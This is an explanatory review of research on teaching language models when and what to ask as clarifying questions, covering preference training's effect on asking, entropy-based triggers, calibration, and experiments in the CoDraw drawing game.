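# Training language models to ask clarifying questions: supervision sources and uncertainty-based triggers

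## What a clarifying question is and how a model can be taught to ask one

A clarifying question is a question that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, asks a user to get information it needs to fulfill their request. The model needs this information when the request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something important and several responses would fit. The model can then either guess what the user meant or ask.

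The question "Who is the highest paid football player?" is ambiguous because "football" can mean soccer or American football. In May 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi put it to three leading models in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Claude 3 Sonnet also assumed soccer but named Kylian Mbappé. Gemini assumed American football and named the quarterback Joe Burrow, at $55 million. None of them asked which sport the user had in mind. Asking would have added one short exchange for every user, including those for whom the guess was right, but every user would then have got an answer about the right sport.

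A user notices a wrong guess about football players at once, but often nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly downloadable models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the person or thing it was about, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of the shortened questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% of the answers to the full questions. The increase could have been greater, because some shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer. A reader could not have told the guesses from the other answers, since wrong answers to the shortened questions included a hedge such as "I think" in 27.3% of cases, hardly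 more than the 22.3% for wrong answers to the full ones.

### When to ask and what to ask

Deciding when to ask means choosing, at a given turn, whether to ask a question or to answer or act. Choosing what to ask about is a separate problem, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) defines both as functions for a drawing game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other rebuilds it. The function $f_{when}(s)$ takes the state of the game $s$ (the dialogue so far, the available pictures and the canvas) and returns the probability of asking now. Once the player has decided to ask, $f_{what}(o_i, s)$ returns the probability that the question concerns picture $o_i$, for each of the 28 available pictures. Wording the question comes after both. The paper's models learned $f_{what}$ better than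 $f_{when}$.

### Why models guess by default

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it listed as a limitation that the system should ask about ambiguous queries, but "our current models usually guess what the user intended" (OpenAI, 2022). The training described in the same announcement partly explains why the models guess.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The examples were conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. A model trained this way will ask clarifying questions about as often as the people in its examples did.

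Preference training came next. People compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the original model to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

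OpenAI's trainers ranked alternative versions of a single message. Suppose ten raters see the football question, and six think of soccer while four think of the American game. An answer about soccer immediately satisfies six of them. Asking which sport they mean might satisfy all ten, but only after another exchange, which raters who compare single replies never see. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is why models presume an interpretation.

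Linguists use the term "grounding" for what speakers do to make sure they understand one another. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three forms of it: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". The study took 300 conversations between people, from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns from the same preceding dialogue. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. Clarifying questions made up 3.05% of the human supporters' turns but none of GPT-3.5's, and 3.77% of the human teachers' turns but 0.57% of GPT-3.5's.

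To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, with supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Supervised fine-tuning did not change how well the model's grounding acts matched the human ones. Preference training steadily worsened the match; for clarifying questions, the correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.78. The preference data are consistent with this, since questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones, but that count includes questions of every kind, so it is only weak evidence. In this experiment, the model got worse at placing clarifying questions, while their frequency stayed under 1% of turns before and after. In a second family of models, trained on comparisons made by people, the number of grounding acts also fell.

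Telling a model to ask more questions did not close the gap. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns in the support conversations, compared with 28% for humans, and its agreement with people about where to ask them improved only modestly.

In chat logs from real users, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) also found that models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6%. Human assistants in a comparison corpus asked at the same 2% rate. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and in 3% with human assistants. The comparison is rough because the tasks in the two corpora differ, but it suggests that the human assistants had less to clear up or asked at better moments.

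Later models do ask clarifying questions, though unevenly. By October 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models included an instruction to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model asked in 52% of sessions and another in none. In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), how often agents asked varied more with the software around the model than with the model itself.

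### Where the training signal can come from

If rankings of single replies favour guessing, a model needs another supervision source to learn to ask clarifying questions. A supervision source is whatever supplies the labels, preferences or rewards the model learns from. There are six main candidates.

- Recorded human questions. Two people do a task together by text, and annotators mark the turns in which one asks the other for clarification. Such turns are rare: Madureira and Schlangen put them at 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation and 11% in strict instruction-following. They also describe an "overhearer" problem. A model trained on transcripts learns to predict when somebody else would ask, while having nothing to do itself.
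- Human labels of ambiguity. Annotators mark each request as clear or ambiguous, which is harder than it sounds. In AmbigQA, a collection of search questions with such labels, "when did the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb" counts as ambiguous, because both a date and a time of day would answer it. The question of who sings in the background of "Gold Digger" counts as clear, although earlier annotators had named two different singers.
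- Human judgements of results. People answer the model's question, read the reply that follows and judge that reply. Every comparison then needs an extra exchange, so Zhang and colleagues used a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Their simulator had to know which answer its user wanted and could give it away; in their tests they counted such leaks as failures.
- A computed best policy. Given a probability for each thing the user might mean, a loss for each mistake and a price for each question, one can calculate whether asking is worthwhile and train the model to do the same. This is the value-of-information problem, which Gulati and colleagues trace to work of the 1950s and 1960s. The answer is only as good as the numbers, and the price of bothering a user is hard to pin down.
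- Task outcome. A program checks the finished work and rewards the model if it is right. This needs tasks with checkable results, and somebody or something to answer the questions. The check can also miss the point. When Huang and colleagues left the restrictions out of a task's instructions, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full instructions, and every completed run broke the unstated restrictions. A reward for completion alone would have taught those agents that there was nothing to ask. Nor can one just reward questions: in software engineering, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levels off or declines as their number grows.
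- The model's own uncertainty. This needs no human labels, only the model's probabilities for the possible answers or actions, and it can trigger a question without any further training. But a model may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, in which case nothing the user adds will help. The probabilities may also be wrong.

Example questions suit supervised fine-tuning, and judgements of results suit preference training. When the signal is a numerical reward, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common choice. The model produces several responses to one prompt, each is scored, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every response in the group guesses what the user meant instead of asking, GRPO has no question to reinforce, which is a reason to fine-tune on example questions first.

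### Entropy and calibration

To act on uncertainty one has to measure it, and the usual measure is entropy, which captures how spread out a probability distribution is. If a model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to $n$ options, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ options are equally likely. For the two readings of "football", the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, if each has probability 0.5, and about 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

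The simplest trigger is an entropy threshold, a fixed value above which the model asks. One can apply it to an attribute, a property with a set of possible values, but the maximum entropy depends on the number of values. An object's size (small, medium or large) has a maximum entropy of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, while its orientation (left or right) has a maximum of 1 bit. A threshold of 1.2 bits could therefore trigger a question about size but never one about orientation. Dividing each entropy by its maximum puts both on a scale from 0 to 1.

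Uncertainty-based triggers work only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Suppose a model gives soccer a probability of 0.99 when half its users mean the American game. Its entropy is 0.08 bits, so it won't ask a question under any sensible threshold. Models fresh from their first training on text tend to be well calibrated on many tasks, but RLHF destroys this calibration, as Zhang and colleagues report from earlier work. RLHF, which seems to discourage questions, can therefore also spoil the signal that might have triggered them.

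### Scoring the when-to-ask decision

Recall is the share of underspecified requests on which the model asks a question. The false-positive rate, which measures over-asking, is the share of clear requests on which it asks. Neither figure is very useful alone, since a model that always asks has perfect recall. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, reports both recall on vague instructions (85.6%) and accuracy across vague and clear instructions (83.95%). Other methods in the same test asked at similar rates but differed considerably in accuracy.

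Lowering a threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so both depend on where it is set. Average precision does not require a fixed threshold. To compute it, one ranks all cases by the model's score for asking, finds the precision at each case that called for a question, and averages these values. Precision here is the share of cases down to that point in the ranking that called for a question. If two cases out of five call for a question and the model ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of cases that call for a question, so a low score can still beat chance. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) used a model's uncertainty to predict people's questions and reports an average precision of 0.188, which is above the chance level of 0.142 but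 still a poor match.

Results also depend on whether one scores recognising ambiguity or asking about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, had ten models, GPT-4.1 and older, judge whether questions from AmbigQA were ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but also flagged many clear ones. GPT-4 wrongly flagged only about 10% of the clear questions but recognised just 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were simply given the same questions to answer, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

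## Learning when to ask from questions people asked

The most direct way to teach a model when to ask is to train it on conversations in which people asked questions while doing a task. Those people should have been free to ask or to continue without asking. CoDraw, the clip-art game mentioned earlier, has thousands of such conversations.

### The CoDraw game

*CoDraw* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2017) paired up crowdworkers in a chat window to play a drawing game. The teller sees a scene of children in a park, usually with six clip-art objects. The drawer has an empty canvas and a gallery of 28 pictures, only some of which belong in the scene. The teller describes the scene, and the drawer adds, moves, flips, resizes or deletes pictures to match. They take turns sending messages of up to 140 characters. The teller can look at the canvas only once, at any point in the game. A typical game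 lasts seven rounds and six minutes, and the published dataset contains 9,993 games.

A score from 0 to 5 measures how closely the drawing matches the scene:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{n_{\text{union}}} + \frac{\sum_{i<j} h_{ij}}{n_{\text{union}}\,(n_{\text{int}}-1)}$$

Here $n_{\text{union}}$ is the number of different objects in the scene, the drawing or both, and $n_{\text{int}}$ is the number in both. The score $g_i$ for each shared object $i$ starts at 5. It drops by 1 if the object faces the wrong way, by 1 if the size is wrong, and by the object's distance from its correct position, on a canvas one unit wide and high. For the boy and the girl, it also drops by 0.5 for a wrong facial expression and by 0.5 for a wrong pose. The term $h_{ij}$ subtracts 1 for each pair of objects in the wrong left-to-right order and 1 for each pair in the wrong vertical order.

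A drawer who gets five of six objects exactly right and leaves out the sixth scores 25/6, or 4.17, which is also the average for human pairs on the test scenes. If the only mistake is the direction one object faces, the score drops by just 0.17 points, so a drawer loses little by guessing a detail like that.

Letting the drawer and teller reply to each other still seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues replayed a recorded teller's messages to new human drawers, the average score fell to 3.83. They suggest this is partly because a recording can't answer questions. It also can't react to the new drawer's mistakes. Their drawer models still couldn't ask questions, a simplification they justified by noting that about 62% of drawers' messages were a single word such as "ok".

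### The questions players asked

In *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, Madureira and Schlangen (2023) went back through the drawers' messages to find the clarifying questions. They counted any message in which the drawer sought more information about an earlier instruction to carry it out. They excluded questions like "Anything else to change?", which doesn't refer to a particular instruction. Two annotators judged 13,727 distinct messages and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

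Drawers asked 8,807 clarifying questions, which made up 11.36% of their turns. About 59% of the games had none. In the rest, drawers asked one in 24% of their turns.

Madureira and Schlangen call these questions spontaneous because nobody told the drawers to ask. The drawers asked while trying to act, and a partner was there to answer. A large share of the games contain no questions, which Madureira and Schlangen read as a sign that each drawer decided whether to ask. In some other collections, the questions did not arise this way. For one, workers watched a video of somebody else's task, wrote a question they thought would be useful and then answered it themselves.

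*Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) reports a second round of annotation that recorded what the questions were about. Position, size, direction, relations between objects, and the children's poses or expressions each came up in roughly a fifth of the questions. Typical examples are "sun big?" and "facing left or right?". Some were phrased as commands, such as "describe the boy please". About 80% of the questions concerned the instruction the teller had just given, and 78% got a reply in the teller's next message.

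### Predicting when a person would ask

Madureira and Schlangen trained a predictor in 2023 that judges, after each message from the teller, whether the drawer will ask a question now. Its inputs are the drawer's canvas, the earlier dialogue and the teller's latest message. Ready-made image and text networks convert each input into a list of numbers, and a small neural network trained on 62,067 turns combines these lists into a probability that the drawer will ask.

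On the test games, the predictor's average precision was 0.347. A random ranking would score 0.113, and logistic regression, a much simpler model, scored 0.287 on the same inputs. So the network had learned something, but it was still poor at predicting when people would ask. The same kind of network scored 0.988 at identifying whether a message the drawer had already written was a clarifying question.

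To see what the predictor relied on, Madureira and Schlangen removed one input at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of games, where the full model scored 0.399. Removing the teller's latest message lowered the score by only 0.050, although that is usually the message a drawer needs to clarify. Removing the earlier dialogue lowered it by 0.109. Most of this drop came from losing the drawer's own messages. Removing only those lowered the score by 0.087, compared with 0.001 for the teller's earlier messages. The model had apparently learned more about which drawers tend to ask than about which instructions are unclear.

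### Training a model that also draws

Madureira and Schlangen suspected that the predictor did badly because it was an overhearer. It never had to place a picture itself, so it never had to deal with a gap in an instruction. Psychologists have found that human overhearers also understand less than the person being addressed, who can show confusion and get an explanation. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes how an overhearer in a picture-matching task may identify the speaker's intended picture early, late or never.

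If this was the problem, learning to draw should help. In their 2024 experiments, Madureira and Schlangen tested three hypotheses:

- A model that also predicts drawing actions will predict more accurately when people ask.
- A model trained only on drawing actions will be less certain of them at turns where people asked, and for the pictures they asked about.
- A model that has already learned to predict drawing actions will predict more accurately what people ask about.

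The new models used a Transformer, which receives a list of the 28 gallery pictures with their properties, such as size and position. It relates each picture to the others, to the recent dialogue and, in some versions, to an image of the canvas. Small networks then use the result to predict whether the drawer will add or delete, move, flip or resize each picture. A further network uses the average of the information about all 28 pictures to decide when to ask, and the information about each picture separately to decide what to ask about.

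The overhearer predicts only questions, while the action-taker predicts both questions and drawing actions. The action-detector sees the canvas before and after the drawer's changes, so it only has to recognise what the drawer did. The table gives the average precision of the overhearer with the gallery and dialogue as inputs, and of the best variant of each of the other two.

| Model | When to ask | What to ask about |
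|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Overhearer | 0.384 | 0.697 |
| Action-taker | 0.393 | 0.753 |
| Action-detector | 0.416 | 0.739 |

Learning to draw barely helped the models learn when to ask. The action-taker beat the overhearer only when it passed its action predictions to the component that decides when to ask. Without that step, it scored 0.378. The action-detector did somewhat better, but Madureira and Schlangen judged the gains too small to confirm their hypothesis.

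They found some support for the idea about certainty, since a model with no training on questions was less certain, on average, where people had asked. For each picture, they measured certainty as the difference between the model's probabilities of acting and not acting, $|P(\text{act}) - P(\text{not act})|$, which is 0 when the model is evenly split and 1 when it is sure. It averaged 0.838 for pictures that people asked about and 0.952 for other pictures. The least certain picture of a turn averaged 0.363 when the drawer asked and 0.525 when the drawer didn't.

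But the scores overlapped heavily, and on their own they predicted when people asked questions with an average precision of 0.080, below the 0.113 of a random ranking. This is odd, because the scores differed in the expected direction. The test may have understated the signal by ranking turns in the wrong order, from most to least certain, which would produce a number like this. The signal is probably weak anyway, since Testoni and Fernández used another measure of uncertainty on CoDraw and did only slightly better than chance.

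Predicting what people asked about went much better, and learning to draw gave a clear benefit here, raising average precision from 0.697 to 0.753. This task is easier in some ways, because it is already given that the drawer will ask, and most questions concern the latest instruction, so the pictures mentioned there are good candidates. Even a model given only the gallery scored 0.332, because people ask about some pictures, such as the boy and the girl, more than others.

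### Why the timing is hard to learn

The rarity of questions, about one turn in nine, can't be the main problem. Recognising a question after the drawer has written it involves the same share of positive cases, and the 2023 network did that almost perfectly. Predicting what people ask about involves a similar share, 14.7%, and the models did well at it with far fewer turns to learn from. Madureira and Schlangen also tried changing the balance of the training data and penalising mistakes on questions more heavily, with similar results.

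Another possibility, that the models were too weak, is harder to rule out. The 2024 models used BERT and ResNet, text and image networks from the 2010s, and Madureira and Schlangen note, crediting a reviewer, that stronger networks might do better. Still, they had made five improvements to the 2023 design, including adding the gallery and a more detailed representation of the text, which together raised average precision from 0.347 to at most 0.416.

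More recent models also struggle as overhearers. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) used dialogues in which one person guides another along a route, each with a slightly different map. A model had to judge whether both people had the same landmark in mind when one mentioned, for example, "the parked van". When they don't, a clarifying question could help. From the dialogue alone, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 67.7% of the cases without a shared interpretation. With both maps, it was more accurate overall but caught only 51.8% of those cases, because it tended to treat landmarks on the maps as evidence that the two people understood each other. The model is small and had no special training for the task, so the result doesn't show what a large model trained on people's questions could do.

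The third explanation is that people follow no common rule about when to ask, which would limit what even a very strong model could learn from their questions. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) tried the prediction task on people. Three annotators were each given 90 turns from CoDraw games, and half of those turns had led to a question. For each turn, they saw one to three turns of dialogue, the canvas and the gallery, then chose what to do next and could type a question.

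The three annotators asked questions in 36% to 85% of the turns. Their agreement on when to ask, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting the original drawer as a fourth annotator reduced it to 0.02. By contrast, the two annotators in the 2023 study had agreed almost perfectly on whether a message was a question.

The paper also compares the annotators with trained models by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The comparison is misleading because half the turns the annotators judged contained a question, and questions are much rarer in the full collection. The annotators averaged 0.51 at predicting the original drawer's decision, and the models reached 0.41. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on the annotators' turns but only about 0.18 on the full collection. So the annotators did about as well as chance, while the models clearly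 beat it. The models may have done so by picking up drawers' habits, as the 2023 tests with missing inputs suggest.

This was a small pilot study. Two of the annotators worked in the researchers' lab, and none had a partner who could answer. But the games also suggest that drawers differ. If every turn had the same 11.36% chance of containing a question, about 39% of games of average length would have none, but 59% actually had none. Questions therefore cluster in certain games. Game length and the tellers' clarity may explain part of this. However, in the 2024 paper on drawing actions, one drawer responded to vague opening instructions by drawing without asking anything, while another went through many rounds of questions.

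The published data do not identify the players, so nobody can properly separate the drawers' habits. Kim and colleagues report that the five most active of their 616 players did 27% of the tasks, so a few people may have had a large influence.

Drawers also had reason not to ask, because they could draw something roughly right and correct it later, perhaps after the teller's peek. People do much the same in Minecraft. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 dialogues in which one player tells another how to build a structure in the game. The instructions included 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game world, such as "the red end" of a structure. The human players asked about none of them at the time. They often built something first and then checked with a question like "like that?". Llama 3.3 70B, told to ask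 when something was unclear, asked about five of the 16, though the study did not measure whether its questions would have helped. A model trained to imitate the human players would learn to guess first and check afterwards.

Of the three explanations, the lack of a common rule fits the evidence best, though weak models may have contributed. It also fits Madureira and Schlangen's broader argument about learning from transcripts. They distinguish an instruction's clarification potential, which is everything one could ask about it, from a particular person's clarification need. If somebody says that magpies are building a nest outside, one listener might answer "Awesome!" and another might ask "Building what?". A transcript records only one listener's reaction, not what that listener understood. Training then treats asking as wrong at every turn where the drawer didn't ask, even if another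 drawer would have.

Madureira and Schlangen propose showing annotators several possible questions at each turn and having them mark the reasonable ones. For training, they favour reinforcement learning, in which the model plays the game and learns from the results of asking or not asking. This requires a partner who can answer, and a simulated partner has to be realistic. They also recommend judging a model by how much its questions help in the game, since a useful assistant doesn't have to ask when a person would.

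## A drawing agent that asks when its entropy passes a threshold

An agent could ask whenever its own predictions are uncertain, instead of copying when people ask. Testoni and Fernández tried this in CoDraw. They first found only a weak connection between a drawer model's uncertainty and the turns where people asked questions. They then built an agent that asks about an object's size when the entropy of its size prediction passes a threshold. This agent got more sizes right than versions that took their timing from people.

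### Measuring a drawer's uncertainty

Testoni and Fernández started from the silent drawer model that Kim and colleagues released. An LSTM, an older type of text network, processes each message word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. A second network combines this list with the current canvas and scores each of the game's 58 pictures. The model draws every picture that scores above zero and predicts its size, orientation and position.

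These outputs take different forms, so each needs its own measure of uncertainty:

- Choice of picture. The score itself serves as the measure. A picture that barely clears zero is an uncertain choice.
- Size and orientation. The model gives a probability to each possible value, and the measure is the entropy of these probabilities.
- Position. The model predicts two coordinates without any probabilities, so there is no entropy to compute. Testoni and Fernández trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and measured how much their coordinates varied.

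If the model drew several pictures in a turn, they kept the most uncertain value of each measure.

### Comparing the model's uncertainty with people's questions

Testoni and Fernández then used logistic regression to predict, from these four numbers alone, whether the human drawer asked a question at that turn. They fitted the regression on 70% of the 1,002 games in the CoDraw test set and tested it on the rest.

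The regression's average precision was 0.188, compared with 0.142 by chance, a small but statistically significant difference. Its F1 score was slightly lower than that of random guessing (0.47 against 0.51), probably because it almost never predicted a question.

Only uncertainty about the choice of picture had significant predictive power. Uncertainty about size had almost none, with a regression coefficient of at most 0.006, so going from complete certainty to complete uncertainty would change the predicted odds of a question by only about 1%.

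As the model got better at drawing over 15 rounds of training, its similarity score rose from 3.03 to 3.34, but the average precision rose only from 0.184 to 0.188. Replacing the LSTM with BERT or RoBERTa, two larger text networks, didn't help either, giving an average precision of about 0.18.

Testoni and Fernández also tried splitting the uncertainty in two, using several copies of the model. If $p_n$ is the prediction of copy $n$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction of all $N$ copies, then

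$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n) + \text{disagreement}.$$

If one copy assigns probability 1 to a tree being small and another assigns probability 1 to it being large, each has an entropy of 0, but the average of their predictions has an entropy of 1 bit, all from disagreement. If both copies give the two sizes equal probability, the entropy is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. Adding these two quantities to the regression left the average precision at about 0.19.

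The connection may be weak partly because people are inconsistent about when they ask questions. Testoni and Fernández found 2,274 opening instructions in which the teller mentioned at least one picture but no size, such as "a tree to the left a few inches from the edge". The drawer replied with a question to 23% of these, and 27% of those questions were about size, so only about 6% of the instructions led to a question about size. Of 240 opening instructions that gave no location, 49% led to a question, and 48% of those questions were about location, so about 24% of the instructions led to a question about location. Drawers also asked a question after 7.6% of the opening instructions that named one picture and gave both its size and its location.

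Testoni and Fernández take this low rate of questions as evidence that people disagree about when to ask. But the rate could also be low because most people follow the same rule, such as waiting to see whether the teller mentions the size later, which would be sensible for an opening instruction. The lack of agreement among Madureira and Schlangen's three annotators is better evidence that people disagree.

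People and models also differ in Minecraft, where Madge and colleagues found little correlation between the questions human builders asked and those language models asked. The human builders sometimes interrupted to guess at the overall plan, asking questions like "Are we repeating the structure?" None of the models did this.

### How the agent decides to ask

Whatever the reason for the mismatch, a model's uncertainty may still be a good guide to what that model needs to know. The agent that Testoni and Fernández built to test this asks only about size, because every picture has a size and tellers often leave it out. Each turn goes as follows:

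1. The teller sends an instruction. The model chooses the pictures to draw and gives each one a probability of being small, medium or large.
2. The agent computes the entropy of these three probabilities for each picture.
3. If any entropy is above the threshold, the agent asks about that picture, or about the two with the highest entropy if several are above it. The question always has the form "what size is the ___?", which is the commonest wording among human drawers.
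4. A program looks up the true size in the target scene and answers in the teller's place, in the form "The ___ is ___".
5. The model receives the question, the answer and the current canvas, and draws again.

For the last step to work, Testoni and Fernández had to change the original model in two ways. First, they gave it the whole of the latest exchange instead of only the teller's latest message, because an answer like "The tree is large" is easier to use along with the question it answers. Second, they trained it on the pictures that people changed at each turn as well as those they added. The original model had learned only from added pictures, so it would tend to give a low score to a tree already on the canvas and leave it as it was, whatever the answer.

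The agent is tiny by current standards, with about 3.35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It trains in around 15 minutes on one graphics card.

Testoni and Fernández tested thresholds of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. To see what these mean, suppose that the model gives a tree a probability of 0.6 of being small, 0.3 of being medium and 0.1 of being large. The entropy is

$$H = 0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.3} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.30 \text{ bits},$$

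which is above all three thresholds. The table adds two more confident predictions.

| Small / medium / large | Entropy (bits) | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.30 | asks | asks | asks |
| 0.8 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.88 | asks | asks | draws |
| 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.22 | draws | draws | draws |

The example assumes that the thresholds are in bits, although Testoni and Fernández computed entropy with SciPy, a software library whose entropy function uses natural logarithms by default. With natural logarithms, the entropy of three options can't exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.099, so a threshold of 1.1 would never trigger a question. But that threshold triggered at least one question in 57.1% of games, so the thresholds must be in bits, where the maximum is 1.58.

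If the two less likely sizes are equally likely, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 asks whenever the probability it assigns to the most likely size is below about 0.96. That cutoff falls to about 0.87 for a threshold of 0.7 and about 0.73 for a threshold of 1.1.

But a guess can be less likely to be wrong even when the entropy is higher. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to small and medium, and 0 to large. The entropy is 1 bit, so with a threshold of 1.1 bits the agent draws without asking and gets the size wrong half the time. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the entropy is 1.18 bits and the agent asks, although its best guess would be wrong only 30% of the time. An agent that instead asked whenever its highest probability was below 0.6 would ask in the first case and draw in the second.

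### What the questions achieved

Testoni and Fernández compared the agent with the original silent drawer and with two versions of the agent that used human questions to decide when to ask. One asked at the turns where the human drawer in the same game had asked about size. The other used Madureira and Schlangen's predictor, trained on people's questions, to decide when to ask, and used entropy only to choose which picture to ask about.

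The table gives the share of drawn pictures that were the right size, the similarity score, and how often the agent asked. The last column is an average over all games, including those without a question.

| When the agent asks | Size accuracy | Similarity score | Games with a question | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (silent drawer) | 76.9% | 3.31 | 0% | 0 |
| When the human drawer asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 | – | – |
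| When the trained predictor says so | 80.1% | 3.34 | – | up to 1.5 |
| Entropy above 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 | 57.1% | 1.05 |
| Entropy above 0.7 | 86.0% | 3.39 | 84.7% | 2.28 |
| Entropy above 0.3 | 87.3% | 3.40 | 96.6% | 3.51 |

All three thresholds beat both versions with human timing, but the gain per added question shrinks as the threshold falls. Going from the silent drawer to a threshold of 1.1 adds about one question per game and 5.5 percentage points of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds 1.2 questions and 3.6 points, and lowering it to 0.3 adds another 1.2 questions but only 1.3 points. This is consistent with questions being more useful when entropy is higher.

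The similarity score rose by much less than the size accuracy. Human drawers reach 4.42 on Testoni and Fernández's version of the score, which weights its components equally. The best size-only agent therefore closed about 8% of the gap between the silent drawer and people. It couldn't have done much better, because a picture's size is only a small part of the score. When the agent could also ask about orientation, the score rose to 3.46.

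The figures for human timing look worse than they should because people seldom asked about size. Testoni and Fernández took the games in which each version asked something and reran them without the questions. In these games, questions with human timing raised size accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but across all games this version was only 0.4 points better than the silent drawer, which suggests that it asked in only about 6% of them. The same calculation for the three thresholds gives 56%, 83% and 95% of games, close to the true figures in the table, so the 6% estimate is probably about right.

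Even in the games with questions, human timing helped less than entropy did. The thresholds raised size accuracy in these games by 9.8 to 11.0 points, and the predictor raised it by 7.1. Part of this difference may come from the number of questions per game, which was between 1.84 and 3.63 for the thresholds. The agent's fixed wording doesn't seem to explain why human timing helped less, because the gains were even smaller and no longer statistically significant when Testoni and Fernández used the human drawers' own questions instead.

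For a fairer test, Testoni and Fernández compared the entropy-based agent with the predictor and with an agent that asked at random turns, holding the number of questions constant. Entropy gave higher size accuracy than either, even when the agent asked very few questions. The predictor did about as well as random timing, so what it had learned about drawers' habits apparently didn't help the agent get sizes right.

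Testoni and Fernández also report that questions made the agent better calibrated. They used two measures:

- Expected calibration error. One groups predictions by their stated probability and finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct predictions. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. It fell from 0.10 for the silent drawer to 0.05 for the agent with a threshold of 0.3.
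- Brier score. One takes the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for the correct size, 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up. A prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a small tree scores $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. The average fell from 0.36 to 0.28, and lower is better.

These improvements are less impressive than they sound because the agent had been told many of the answers. A model that has just read "The tree is large" can easily be both confident and right about the tree's size. The trigger depends on calibration before the agent asks, which the silent drawer's error of 0.10 measures more closely.

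### Calibration and unclear instructions

Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, looked more closely at whether calibration helps a model detect unclear instructions. They began with a simple game in which a listener sees two objects, such as a yellow circle and a yellow triangle, and receives one word that should identify one of them. "Triangle" does this, but "yellow" fits both. They trained small neural networks only on clear words, then tested them on ambiguous ones.

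When a word is ambiguous, the listener should give each of the two objects a probability of 0.5. Naszádi and colleagues measured how close it came using the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true object shrinks. Giving both objects 0.5 yields a penalty of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A single network averaged 1.71, about the same as always giving one object a probability of 0.97 and being wrong half the time. The entropy of such a prediction is only about 0.2 bits, so it wouldn't pass even the drawing agent's lowest threshold. Averaging the predictions of ten networks reduced the penalty to 0.71, close to the ideal 0.69. On unambiguous words, both the single network and the average of ten were always right.

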